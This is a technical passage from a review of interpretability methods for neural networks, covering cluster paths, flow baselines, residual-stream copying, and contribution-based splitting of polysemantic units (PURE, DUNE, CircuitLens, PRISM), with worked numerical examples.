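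Cluster 6 would be hard to name from its sources, because "faces turned to the right" gives no hint of hats. Yet the second layer's activation vectors must carry information about hats, because the third layer receives no other input. K-means discarded that information by giving each image a single label, based on a property that affected the vector more, such as the direction of the face. The colour yellow disappeared from Rumbelow's wide regions for the same reason. The label "rosy cheeks" would also be hard to infer from its sources. Its flow comes mainly from two clusters in the third layer, and the rosy-cheeked faces in one differ in hair colour from those in the other, so the two clusters indicate something about hair but nothing about cheeks.

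Flows are more informative in the third example, a recurrent network that reads the position of a pen as it writes a digit. Here the earlier layer is the same hidden layer at the previous time step. At step 21, many twos, threes and sevens are in cluster 24, whose members have a rounded stroke at the top right. Sevens move to cluster 26 once the stroke has gone far enough down to rule out the other two digits. Twos and threes move to cluster 3 and stay together until the threes move to cluster 5.

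The unfinished strokes in cluster 3 would be hard to name on their own. With the flows, a reader can describe them as strokes that are no longer a seven but could still become a two or a three. The first part of this description comes from where the strokes were before, and the second from where they go next. The task suits the method because a half-drawn digit has few possible continuations and the network has to keep track of them.

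### Measuring paths

*Cluster Paths*, by Kroeger and Bindschaedler, builds on PathFinder and adds ways to measure how good such a description is. A path is the list of clusters an input passes through, such as 2→5→1. For *n* inputs and *L* clustered layers, the paper defines four quantities:

- Path complexity is the number of possible paths, Ω = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L, where K₁ is the number of clusters in the first of these layers, and so on. A person can only take in a description with a small Ω.
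- Weighted purity is the share of inputs that belong to the commonest class on their own path, (1/n) Σ_γ max_j n_γj, where n_γj is the number of inputs of class *j* on path γ.
- Path agreement measures how far paths survive a disturbance to the input, (1/n) Σ_i (1 − d_i/L), where d_i is the number of layers in which input *i* changes cluster. An input that changes cluster in one layer out of four scores 0.75.
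- Decision-alignment faithfulness is the share of inputs for which the path alone predicts the network's answer, (1/n) Σ_i 1[g(γ_i) = f(x_i)]. Here f(x_i) is the network's answer and g is a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which receives only the path γ_i.

To see whether paths reveal what a network has learned, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained one with a known fault. They added a coloured square to small photographs of cats and dogs. In 90% of the images, the square was red for cats and blue for dogs. The network classified 96.5% of normal test images correctly but only 54% when the colours were random, so it had learned to rely mostly on the square's colour rather than the animal. The researchers then clustered four layers, with 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters, which allows 24 paths. Three of those paths account for nearly all of the 10,000 images.

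| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | a mixture, with 80 to 90 images of each colour |

"Dog" and "blue square" both fit almost every image on the first path, so only the exceptions distinguish the two labels. The path includes 52 cats but only two squares that are not blue, so at least 50 of those cats have blue squares. The network grouped them with the dogs because of the colour. An observer could also have found this by counting colours as well as animals among the members of the last layer's cluster.

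The path also shows how the earlier layers group the images. The images on the third path, whose squares are mostly neither red nor blue, share their first three clusters with the red-square images and separate from them only in the last layer. "No blue square" therefore describes those shared clusters better than "red square". However, each of those layers had only two clusters, so images with other colours had to go in one or the other. With a third cluster, they might have separated sooner.

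### How much of the network's behaviour a path captures

The planted fault was easy to find because one property decided nearly everything. A more typical test used CelebA faces and a network that sorts them into five groups: bald, black, blond, brown and grey hair. With five clusters in each of four layers, the path predicted the network's answer 81% of the time. Accuracy rose to 88% with 10 clusters in the last layer and about 90% with 15, then levelled off. Going from five to 15 clusters in that layer also tripled the number of possible paths, from 625 to 1,875.

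The last layer alone, with five clusters, gave only 71%. That layer's activations are the network's five output scores, and the highest score is the answer, so the activations determine the answer completely. The missing 29% is due to information lost in the k-means clustering. If clustering loses this much at the output, where the groups should be clearest, a flow between two hidden layers may also miss much of what passes between them.

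Kroeger and Bindschaedler next tested the paths by adding random noise to the images and by shifting them. The paper's summary gives 96% path agreement under noise. In the detailed results, agreement is at least 97% for noise with a standard deviation up to 0.10 and falls to 90% at 0.25, where accuracy is still 93%. Shifting an image by up to 5% of its width and height had more effect, lowering agreement to about 81%, with accuracy at 91%. The researchers see these drops in agreement as an early warning that the network's internal activity is changing before its answers do. The effect of shifting also counts against naming the clusters after hair colour alone, because shifting a photograph doesn't change hair colour.

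Comparing paths that differ in one layer can show what an earlier cluster contributes to a description. Two paths for grey hair, 2→1→2→4 and 1→1→2→4, differ only in their first cluster. One has men and women in photographs with yellow and pink tints, and the other has men in formal suits with dark grey hair. The later clusters combine these groups, so their names can't include the tint or the suit. The network may still use these features to recognise grey hair in each group.

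The researchers used the same comparison to name clusters in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Using 150,000 photographs, they grouped the activations of three blocks into 20 clusters each and those of the output into 100. For a set of paths that differed in only one block, they showed the images to GPT-4o-mini, a language model, and asked what distinguished the branches. In one set, the branches in the middle block were named "clear-sky backdrop", "cloudy backgrounds", "natural perches" and "manmade perches". This method improves the choice of examples for inspection, because holding the other layers fixed removes differences unrelated to the cluster. A name found this way describes the cluster's members on those paths, and its members on other paths may need a different name.

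The 150,000 images took 28,712 of the 800,000 possible paths through the transformer, an average of about five images per path. The 1,000 most common paths cover 47% of the images, which suggests that the model concentrates on a small number of routes. The paper bases this interpretation on the images taking only 3.6% of the possible paths, but that is weaker evidence because 150,000 images can't take more than 150,000 paths.

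The paper's last test uses rare paths to detect inputs unlike the training data. Kroeger and Bindschaedler replaced each activation vector with six summary numbers, such as its mean and maximum, and clustered those. The detector flagged an input if its path was rare in the training data. They tested it on three image classifiers with seven kinds of foreign input, including pure noise. The average AUROC was 0.97 for each classifier, against 0.94, 0.96 and 0.79 for the best of three other methods. They chose the number of clusters using images from the same collection as one of the seven foreign sets, which may have raised the scores a little. The result shows that paths carry information about how typical an input is, but the detector doesn't depend on anyone knowing what the clusters mean.

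### The flow to expect by chance

Any two ways of dividing the same inputs into groups will overlap. If someone sorted the digit images by the last digit of their file numbers, every group would share images with every cluster, and a Sankey diagram would show bands between them. Interpreting a flow therefore requires knowing how large it would be if the two clusters were unrelated.

Suppose that there are *N* inputs, of which n_a are in the earlier cluster and n_b in the later one. If membership of one has no bearing on membership of the other, a share n_b/N of the earlier cluster's members should land in the later cluster. The expected flow is then n_a × n_b / N, and the ratio of observed to expected flow is

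F × N / (n_a × n_b)

Chance would give a ratio of 1. In the following example, 200 of 1,000 inputs are in a later cluster T.

| Earlier cluster | Members | Flow into T | Expected flow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 600 | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| Q | 100 | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| R | 300 | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |

On a Sankey diagram, the band from P would be the widest, twice as wide as the one from Q. But P supplies 60% of T only because it holds 60% of all the inputs, whereas members of Q are three times as likely as the average input to be in T. If P consisted of outdoor scenes and Q of dogs, someone using the raw counts might name T after the outdoors, even though the ratios would favor a name to do with dogs. The low ratio for R is also informative, since whatever its members have in common makes an input less likely to be in T.

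Dividing each flow by the size of the earlier cluster gives a transition probability of 20% for P, 60% for Q and about 7% for R. These figures have the same weakness unless the reader compares them with the 20% of all inputs that are in T.

The ratio is also part of mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, use it to compare the activity of single units in successive layers. For clusters it is

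MI = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

where p(a, b) is F/N, p(a) is n_a/N and p(b) is n_b/N. The fraction inside the logarithm is the ratio above. In the example, with logarithms to base 2, an input's earlier cluster provides 0.086 bits of information about whether the input is in T. The full uncertainty is 0.722 bits, so the earlier clusters account for about 12% of it, although one of the ratios is as high as 3.

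A ratio is of little use without the count, especially for small clusters, where a high ratio can easily arise by chance. If the expected flow is half an input, a flow of two or more will occur by chance about 9% of the time, giving a ratio of at least 4.

İrsoy and Alpaydın give raw counts without a baseline, but this doesn't matter for the zeros. With 30 clusters in one layer and 15 in the next, two clusters of average size would share 60,000 / 450, or about 133 images, by chance. About a tenth of the training images are zeros, so the largest of the four routes has roughly 1,600, far more than chance would produce. The hat example is weak evidence of any connection, because five random images would usually come from five different clusters out of 100 even if the earlier clusters had no bearing on hats.

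Hohman and colleagues ran into the same problem with Summit. They found five channels that were strongly active whatever the image showed, including one that responded to the edge of the picture. These channels appeared to be important in many classes. The researchers removed them and regenerated all their graphs.

A ratio well above 1 still doesn't show that the network has learned a connection. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein, 2015) proves that networks with random weights tend to preserve the distances between inputs. Inputs that are close together in one layer of an untrained network will therefore tend to be close in the next, and the flows between their clusters will exceed chance. One could find out what training has added by counting flows in an untrained copy of the network and comparing. Neither PathFinder nor *Cluster Paths* reports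 this comparison.

### Flows that come from copying

Transformers also produce strong flows because the residual stream carries earlier content forward. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) write the change made by layer ℓ as a_ℓ + m_ℓ, the output of its attention block plus that of its MLP block. If this sum is small compared with the stream, most inputs hardly move and keep the same neighbours. K-means will then find nearly the same groups in both layers, and the diagram will show wide bands between them, even though the layer may have done very little to those inputs.

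The sum is often small. In Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, Csordás and colleagues found that the sum drops sharply relative to the stream around the middle of the network and grows again only in the last few layers. Fernando and Guitchounts measured individual units in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B before and after each attention block. Even in the earliest layers, a unit's value at one point correlated with its value at the next at more than 0.8, and the correlation rose in later layers.

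*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 95% between some neighbouring layers and calls those layers idle. That word may be too strong, because a layer that adds a vector a third as long as the residual stream, at right angles to it, still leaves a cosine of about 0.95. All residual vectors also share a large component, which raises the cosine. The correlations in Llama are better evidence of copying, because calculating a correlation removes each unit's average.

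The clearest measurement of copying between groups comes from an image classifier. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) studied ResNet152, whose blocks also add their output to their input. They found the 30 nearest neighbours of each of 90,000 photographs at every block. Over most of the network, about 95% of an image's neighbours were the same from one block to the next, and it took 20 to 30 layers for half of them to change. Only 55% stayed the same at layer 142, and 61% at layer 151. Images of the same class came together in this last part of the network, where the share of an image's neighbours from its own class rose from 10% at layer 142 to 72% near the output.

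A Sankey diagram of ResNet152 would therefore have its widest bands where the images stay in the same groups, and narrower, more tangled bands where the network forms its classes. A wide band connects a cluster to an earlier version of itself, with much the same members and the same possible names. The flows at layer 142 would be more useful for naming a late cluster, because the earlier groups there differ from the later ones.

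One way to reduce the effect is to compare layers that are further apart. The vision transformer experiment did this by taking every fourth block, but this doesn't remove copying and makes it harder to tell where a change took place. Another way is to cluster a_ℓ + m_ℓ, the part that the layer adds, instead of the whole stream. The clusters would then describe what the layer added, though a later layer takes the whole stream as input.

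### Shared inputs and causes

A flow may be only a correlation even if it is well above chance, exceeds the flow in an untrained network and is not a copy. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method but has the same problem. It links named concepts in neighbouring layers, such as "cornered shape" and "digit 7", by measuring whether they rise and fall together across images. It leaves out links from a concept to itself, which removes the most obvious copies. But sevens have corners, so the two concepts would rise and fall together even if the network recognised each separately.

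They also scale the correlations from each concept so that they add up to 1, and treat the results as probabilities of moving from one concept to the next. Correlations of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03 would become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which makes weak correlations look like substantial flows. Because the method ignores the sign of a correlation, a concept that suppresses another can score as highly as one that supports it.

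Kroeger and Bindschaedler write that cluster paths provide "layer-wise statistical correlation as opposed to causal, neuron-specific guarantees", and recommend using them alongside methods that trace the network's computation. One of their cases shows why. Two paths to the answer "blond" differ only in the first clustered layer. One has fair-haired women against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, and the other has platinum blondes against plain black or white. All the mistakes among the example images are on the warm path, where the network calls several brown-haired people blond. The researchers think that the background and the person's gender probably outweighed the hair. But warm light may also make brown hair look fairer, or the hair in those pictures may be on the border between brown and blond. The images would follow the same path under all three explanations, so testing the first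 would require changing the background without changing the hair.

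## Tracing each example back one layer

A flow shows which inputs two clusters share but leaves out the weights that connect the layers. With these weights, a researcher can calculate how much each earlier unit adds to a later unit's activity, first for a whole cluster and then for each example in it.

### The average of a cluster

Up to the nonlinearity, the calculation is exact. Unit *j*'s total is the weighted sum of the earlier activations plus the bias. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the weights and the bias are the same for every input. Averaging over the members of a cluster C therefore gives

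mean_C(z_j) = w_j1·mean_C(x_1) + … + w_jn·mean_C(x_n) + b_j

where z_j is the total. The same equation holds for the average over all inputs, and subtracting that one cancels the bias:

mean_C(z_j) − mean(z_j) = Σ_i w_ji · [mean_C(x_i) − mean(x_i)]

The cluster's mean total differs from the overall mean total by the weights times the difference between the earlier layer's mean activations for the cluster and for all inputs. This product is a sum with one term for each earlier unit, so the largest terms show which earlier units set the cluster apart. The equation holds for any group of inputs, so a researcher can form clusters from the activations after the nonlinearity and still apply the equation to the totals before the nonlinearity.

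For example, the sevens in a cluster might all have a top bar and a slanted stroke. One earlier unit detects the bar, another detects the stroke, and both have an activation of 0.9 on every seven in the cluster. A unit in the next layer has weights of 2.0 from the bar unit and 0.1 from the stroke unit, and a bias of −1.

| Marks in the image | From the bar | From the stroke | Total | Activation after ReLU |
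|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar and stroke | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Bar alone | 1.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stroke alone | 0 | 0.09 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Every member shows both marks, so looking at the members gives no reason to prefer one over the other. We can tell from the weights that the bar alone activates the unit almost as strongly as both marks together, and that the stroke alone does not activate it. Unlike inspection, this method doesn't require an image with only one of the marks, which is an advantage in cases like the dumbbell and the arm. The conclusion does depend on having named the two earlier units correctly.

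If the four kinds of image are equally common, each mark's activation averages 0.45 over all images and 0.9 in the cluster. The equation then gives a difference in totals of 2.0 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945, and the bar accounts for 95% of it. The table shows the same difference, with a mean total of 0.89 in the cluster and −0.055 overall.

The equation fails after ReLU. The mean activation over all four kinds is about 0.42, so the cluster is about 0.47 above it, half of what the equation gives. ReLU turns the two negative totals into zeros, and we can't tell from the earlier layer's averages how many inputs had negative totals or how far below zero those totals were.

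Averages can also hide differences in which inputs activate a unit across a cluster's members. Suppose another unit has weights of 2.0 from both a bar unit and a hook unit, with the same bias of −1. In one cluster, half of the members have only a bar, at 0.9, and the other half have only a hook, at 0.9. In a second cluster, every member has both marks at 0.45. Every member of both clusters has a total of 0.8, and each mark's average contribution is 0.9 in both clusters. Someone looking only at the averages might read both clusters as "bar and hook", although no member of the first has both. Telling the clusters apart requires the contributions on each example.

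### Gradient times activation and relevance propagation

On a single example, a unit's contribution to a unit in the next layer is the weight between them times the earlier unit's activation. Gradient times activation extends this to units connected by something other than a plain weighted sum. The gradient is how fast the later unit's activation changes when the earlier unit's activation changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. For a ReLU unit one layer up, it equals the weight when the unit is active and zero when it isn't. On a seven with both marks, the method gives 1.8 for the bar and 0.09 for the stroke, as before. On an image with only the stroke, the unit is inactive and every contribution is zero, so the method can explain why a unit is active but not why it is inactive.

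Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the later unit's activation, which it treats as an amount of "relevance", and divides this among the earlier units according to how much each put into the total:

R_i = Σ_j (w_ji·x_i / z_j) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of the later unit *j*, and R_i is the amount that reaches the earlier unit *i*. For the seven, R_j and z_j are both 0.89, so they cancel and the bar again receives 1.8. Repeating this step carries relevance back through any number of layers. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) repeats it back to the input, so each pixel of an image gets a score. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs the procedure on the record of operations that software such as PyTorch already keeps for training, so one program can handle different kinds of network.

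The two methods agree for the seven because the network uses ReLU. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that they give the same result whenever the activation functions are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the biases. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that they differ for a curved function because relevance propagation replaces the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For tanh at a total of 0.89, the slope is 0.49 and the ratio is 0.80. The bar would receive 0.89 by the first method and 1.44 by the second. It would still receive 20 times as much as the stroke by either method, because each method multiplies all contributions to a unit by the same number. The choice of method matters more when the calculation adds up routes through several units.

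In practice, relevance propagation also adds a small number ε to the size of z_j to avoid dividing by something close to zero. With an ε of 0.1, the bar's score falls from 1.8 to 1.62, and a unit with a total of only 0.1 would pass back half of its relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the value of ε "kind of arbitrary" and says gradient times activation has the advantage of not needing it.

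Both methods compare each earlier unit's activation with zero, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out for ReLU networks. This can mislead someone who wants to name a cluster. An earlier unit that is equally active on every image can contribute a lot on all the cluster's members, but it contributes just as much on all the other images, so its term in the equation for averages is zero and it can't explain what makes the members different.

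### Splitting a unit by its contributions

In PURE, Dreyer and colleagues use contributions to separate the different features that one unit responds to. They assume that unrelated features reach the unit through different units in the layer below.

They collect the 100 images that activate the unit most. For each image, they use gradient times activation to calculate the contribution of every unit in the layer below, which gives a list with one number per unit. They then group the 100 lists with k-means. Each centroid defines a "virtual" unit, without any change to the network itself. A new image belongs to the virtual unit whose centroid is closest to its own list of contributions.

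People only need to look at the images after they have been grouped. The dog-and-maze unit and the lipstick-and-boar unit both divide cleanly. Another unit's images separate into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Of five units chosen at random from a late layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, two had a single meaning, two divided well, and one seemed to have three meanings, which two groups could not separate. The researchers estimate that a few hundred of the 2,048 units in that layer are clearly polysemantic.

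An alternative is to cluster the images' activation vectors, as O'Mahony and colleagues proposed in 2023. But an activation vector reflects everything in the picture, including things that don't affect the unit. Suppose three units respond to fur, walls and sky, and a later unit has weights of 1, 1 and 0 from them. The activation vector includes the sky unit's activation, even though it has no effect on the later unit.

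| Image | Activations (fur, walls, sky) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | (0.9, 0, 2) | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| Dog indoors | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| Maze outdoors | (0, 0.9, 2) | (0, 0.9, 0) |

The outdoor dog's activations are at a distance of 2 from the indoor dog's but only 1.27 from the maze's, because of the sky. Using contributions instead, the two dogs coincide and the maze is 1.27 away. Dreyer and colleagues found a real case of this in a unit for vegetation on the horizon. Some of its images also contained aeroplanes or boats, which made the activation vectors differ but were irrelevant to the unit.

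To compare the two approaches, the researchers cropped each image to the part that mattered for the unit and passed the crop through CLIP, a network that gives similar vectors to images with similar content. In a good grouping, the CLIP vectors are close together within each group and far apart between groups. PURE did better than clustering activations on three versions of ResNet and with two to five groups per unit. It came close to clustering the crops with DINOv2, another image network, which the researchers regard as an ideal visual separation. Distances between lists of contributions also followed CLIP's distances more closely than distances between activation vectors did.

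### A judge that looks at pictures

The test uses CLIP to check whether a group's pictures look alike, which is a form of inspection. PURE therefore scores higher when its groups are ones that a person looking at the same pictures would probably have made. When the contributions and CLIP give different results, PURE scores lower, even though finding such cases would be the main reason to use the contributions.

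Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of a unit that is active on toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, but clustering by contributions groups them together, and they think the unit detects triangular shapes. They see the disagreement as a weakness of CLIP as a judge and ask whether the aim should be to separate images by how they look or by what they mean to the model. They recommend further tests with human feedback or in controlled settings.

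The reply is right about what CLIP can't show, but it leaves no independent way to check PURE's groupings in the cases that matter most. The researchers arrived at "triangular shapes" by looking at the pictures, and two images can have similar contributions without sharing a nameable property. Contributions can also distort the grouping. This happened for two units whose strongest images came largely from one class (lacewings for one unit, buckeyes for the other), because the contribution lists for that class were so alike. A network with planted features would be a better test, because the correct division would be known in advance.

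### Dividing the weights

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues developed the idea further in *DUNE* (2026). They start from the total before the nonlinearity, where each earlier unit's contribution is exactly its activation times the connecting weight, and use many more examples, up to 400,000 image patches per unit. They scale each list of contributions to length 1, so the grouping depends on which earlier units contributed, not how strongly. They group the lists with HDBSCAN, so the number of groups can differ from unit to unit.

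The next step turns the groups into real units by dividing the original unit's weights among them. If an earlier unit is much more prominent in one group's typical list of contributions than in the others', that group's new unit gets the whole weight. Otherwise the new units share it equally. With a margin of 0.5, a group gets the whole weight if half its score for the earlier unit is still larger than every other group's score. Scores of 0.8 for dogs and 0.1 for mazes give the whole weight to dogs, because 0.4 is more than 0.1. Scores of 0.30 and 0.25 split the weight equally, because 0.15 is less than 0.25. The parts add up to the original weights, so the new units' totals add up to the original total and the network's output doesn't change.

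A unit divided this way might look clearer only because each part is narrower. Bağcı and colleagues tested this by dividing the weights at random, and they also built units from clusters of activation vectors. The table shows the results for a late layer of DINOv2. The first measure is the average cosine similarity between the vectors for a unit's strongest images. The second is how well the presence of one concept, chosen to describe the unit, predicted the unit's activation on new images.

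| Units | Similarity of strongest images | Correlation with one concept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Weights divided at random | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Activation clusters, k-means | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Activation clusters, HDBSCAN | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Contribution clusters, k-means | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Contribution clusters, HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 0.65 | 0.34 |

Random division hardly helps, so the gain comes from the contributions. The activation clusters score much higher on similarity, but that test compares images by their vectors in the same layer used to form those clusters. The second measure is fairer, and also harder, because it includes images that activate the unit only weakly. Contributions score highest on it. Three language models that can read images also judged pairs of units by the images that activate them most strongly. They ranked DUNE first and the k-means activation clusters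 last, below even the random division. Which grouping is "clearest" therefore depends heavily on the measure. With a correlation of 0.34, the best single name accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a typical new unit's activation.

The researchers also tested the units by changing what a network does, a test that depends less on what the pictures look like. They tried to make LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, leave one object out of its captions. To remove a cake, they asked the model whether there was a cake in the image, found the units that pushed the answer most towards "yes", and suppressed them while the model wrote its caption. At settings that removed the object from 53 to 55% of captions, suppressing DUNE's units kept 67% of the other objects, compared with 60% for features from the best SAE and 41% for the original units. The division by contributions thus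 corresponds to something the network can use separately, at least for common objects.

In language models the results were mixed. One unit in the small model Gemma 3 270M responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and DUNE divided it into 24 units, which is a lot to name. Some SAEs and transcoders scored higher than DUNE on three of the four measures of interpretability, although they reproduced the original activations less exactly. DUNE works only on linear layers and simple convolutions, so it can't yet divide an attention head. In a language model, much of what activates a unit arrives from earlier tokens through attention.

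### Contribution sets in a language model

The features of SAEs and transcoders are supposed to have one meaning each, but some still mix several. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes such a feature in an SAE with about 4,000 features. A question about Autobots activates both this feature and, in a larger SAE with about 131,000 features, one for the Transformers franchise. The paper argues that training a larger SAE can solve such problems, because mixed features split into simpler ones. However, the simpler features don't divide up the original feature's texts exactly. The larger SAE also has a broad feature for "change", and many of the texts that activate it do not activate the original feature.

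*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps the feature whole and groups the texts that activate it by what caused each activation. It presents two methods, WeightLens, which works mainly from the weights, and CircuitLens, which works from examples. CircuitLens uses transcoders, so one feature's contribution to a later one on the same token is again the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight. A fuller formula also accounts for the parts of the network between the two layers, with their nonlinearities fixed at their values on that text. An earlier token's contribution through an attention head is how strongly the head attends to that token, times how far the information the head brings from it points towards the feature.

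The researchers take 100 texts for each feature, including some that activate it only weakly. For each text, they list the contributors that stand out, which can be earlier features or attention heads. A head's entry also records how far back it looked. They drop contributors that occur in only a few of the texts and compare the remaining sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of contributors that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

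J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one text's set is {colour, material, clothing} and another's is {colour, material, container}, they share two of four distinct contributors, so their similarity is 0.5. Unlike PURE's lists of numbers, the sets don't show how much each contributor added, so a contributor that barely stands out counts as much as the strongest.

The last step is DBSCAN, an algorithm that puts texts in the same cluster if they are linked by a chain of close neighbours and leaves isolated texts out. (The appendix on settings lists the related HDBSCAN instead.) The usual setting treats two texts as neighbours if their distance, one minus the Jaccard similarity, is at most 0.7, so they need to share only about 30% of their combined contributors.

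The words that activate L12F619 (feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B) are so varied that reading them reveals no general pattern, even within a cluster. But the contributions from attention heads link each activation to particular earlier tokens. In some texts, these are an earlier mention of the same thing. In others, they are words that point to something already known, such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". The feature appears to mark things that the text has already introduced. A reader could have checked this idea against the texts, but it would have been hard to find from a list of activating words. The clustering was less helpful here, because it split what seems to be one property into several groups.

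A feature in layer 21, L21F612, is better evidence that the clusters are useful. One group of its activations falls on words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the", which don't indicate its meaning. The contributors to that group include features for arms and other body parts, for diseases of joints and bones, and for medical procedures on animals. When text ends in "flexion in", the feature helps the model continue with "knee". The contributors to a second group respond to dashes and to expressions that contain them, such as "first-in-first-out". A third group combines medical features with ones for abbreviations and for "@" or "at". A single description of L21F612 would probably leave out at least one of these groups.

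Three contributors turned up in most of the feature's texts, and also in the texts of an unrelated colour feature. Their activations are frequent and hard to interpret. They may contribute to nearly everything, in which case they can't explain any particular cluster. Subtracting each contributor's average over all texts, as in the equation for averages, would show whether they do, but CircuitLens doesn't include this step.

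### What the number of clusters means

The average number of clusters per feature was 1.05 in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. These figures don't necessarily measure how many meanings a typical feature has. Layer 0 has no earlier features to trace back to, only its own attention heads, so its texts have few ways to differ. Its low figure would be expected even if its features had several meanings.

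The figures also depend on the settings. At a distance of 0.7, the colour feature's texts formed one cluster for white clothes and another for green or black containers. A blue frock, white flowers and a grey mouse were left out of both. At 0.8, most of the texts formed a single cluster for colours, often of clothing or containers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think the single cluster is the better interpretation because all the texts share contributors for colours and materials. They judged this from the texts and the contributors' names, without a rule that could be applied to other features.

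To test the resulting descriptions, the researchers compared them with ones that a language model wrote using only texts that strongly activate the feature. "Clarity" measures whether a model can use the description to write new texts that activate the feature. "Purity" measures whether the feature is active only on texts that fit the description. The scores below are for descriptions based on the same large collection of text, and the best possible score is 1.

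| Layer | Clusters per feature | Clarity: CircuitLens | Clarity: activations only | Purity: CircuitLens | Purity: activations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 21 | 2.95 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

CircuitLens improves clarity in all four layers, but it raises purity by more than 0.01 only in layer 0. The largest gain in clarity is also in layer 0, where most features have a single cluster, so clustering can't be the main reason for that gain. Unlike the baseline, CircuitLens also hides the tokens that did not contribute and shows the model which later tokens the feature helped to produce. These changes may account for much of the improvement, and the paper doesn't test the clustering separately.

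### Grouping texts by what they say

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) also groups texts, but without using the earlier layer. The method collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and uses a separate language model to turn each text into a vector that reflects its meaning. K-means sorts the vectors into five groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each group from its 20 most strongly activating texts. Like CircuitLens, the method gives one feature several descriptions, but it is a refined form of inspection.

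Earlier work had labelled a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM produced separate descriptions of it for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences or opinions, and for indefinite articles. To test such descriptions, PRISM has a model write texts that fit them, then measures how reliably those texts activate the neuron more than ordinary text does. The score is an AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for AxBench, so 0.5 is chance level.

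| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | AUC |
|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 |
| Earlier method, one description | 0.64 |
| Descriptions taken from other neurons, best of five | 0.65 |
| Descriptions taken from other neurons, average of five | 0.52 |

The best of PRISM's five descriptions scores 0.85, much better than the earlier method's single description, but choosing the best of five is itself an advantage. The best of five descriptions of other neurons scores 0.65, so that is the fair baseline, and 0.85 is still a clear gain over it. The average PRISM description is no better than the single description. On SAE features from Gemma, PRISM's best description scored 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 of a method that also considers a feature's effect on the output.

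PRISM and CircuitLens should disagree in two kinds of case. The first is a feature like L12F619, which is active in texts on many subjects. Grouping these texts by meaning would probably produce five descriptions of subjects and miss the earlier mention that the texts have in common. The second can occur when texts on one subject activate a feature for different reasons, since PRISM would group them together while CircuitLens would separate them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues criticise grouping by meaning for ignoring causes, but they did not compare their method with PRISM on the same features. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence. It clusters many possible continuations of a prompt using both their meaning and the contributions of the features that produced them.

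### Different mechanisms behind one task

Grouping by contributions is worthwhile only if examples that look alike can depend on different parts of the network. Rai, Geva and Yao examined this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). A circuit is a small part of a network that can perform a task by itself. Researchers usually find one by averaging each connection's contribution over many examples of the task and keeping the connections with the highest averages. They then test the circuit by disabling everything else. A score of 1 means the circuit fully preserves the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means the circuit does no better than the network with all connections disabled.

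This averaging can merge two mechanisms, as it did for the bar and the hook. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, then looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, about as well as circuits found for each task alone. Yet the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one for boxes scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit worked because it contained connections from both circuits, but one could not tell this from its scores.

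The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants in three models, the circuits worked in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object on a list scored 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object, although a person sorting these prompts by what they ask would have little reason to separate them.

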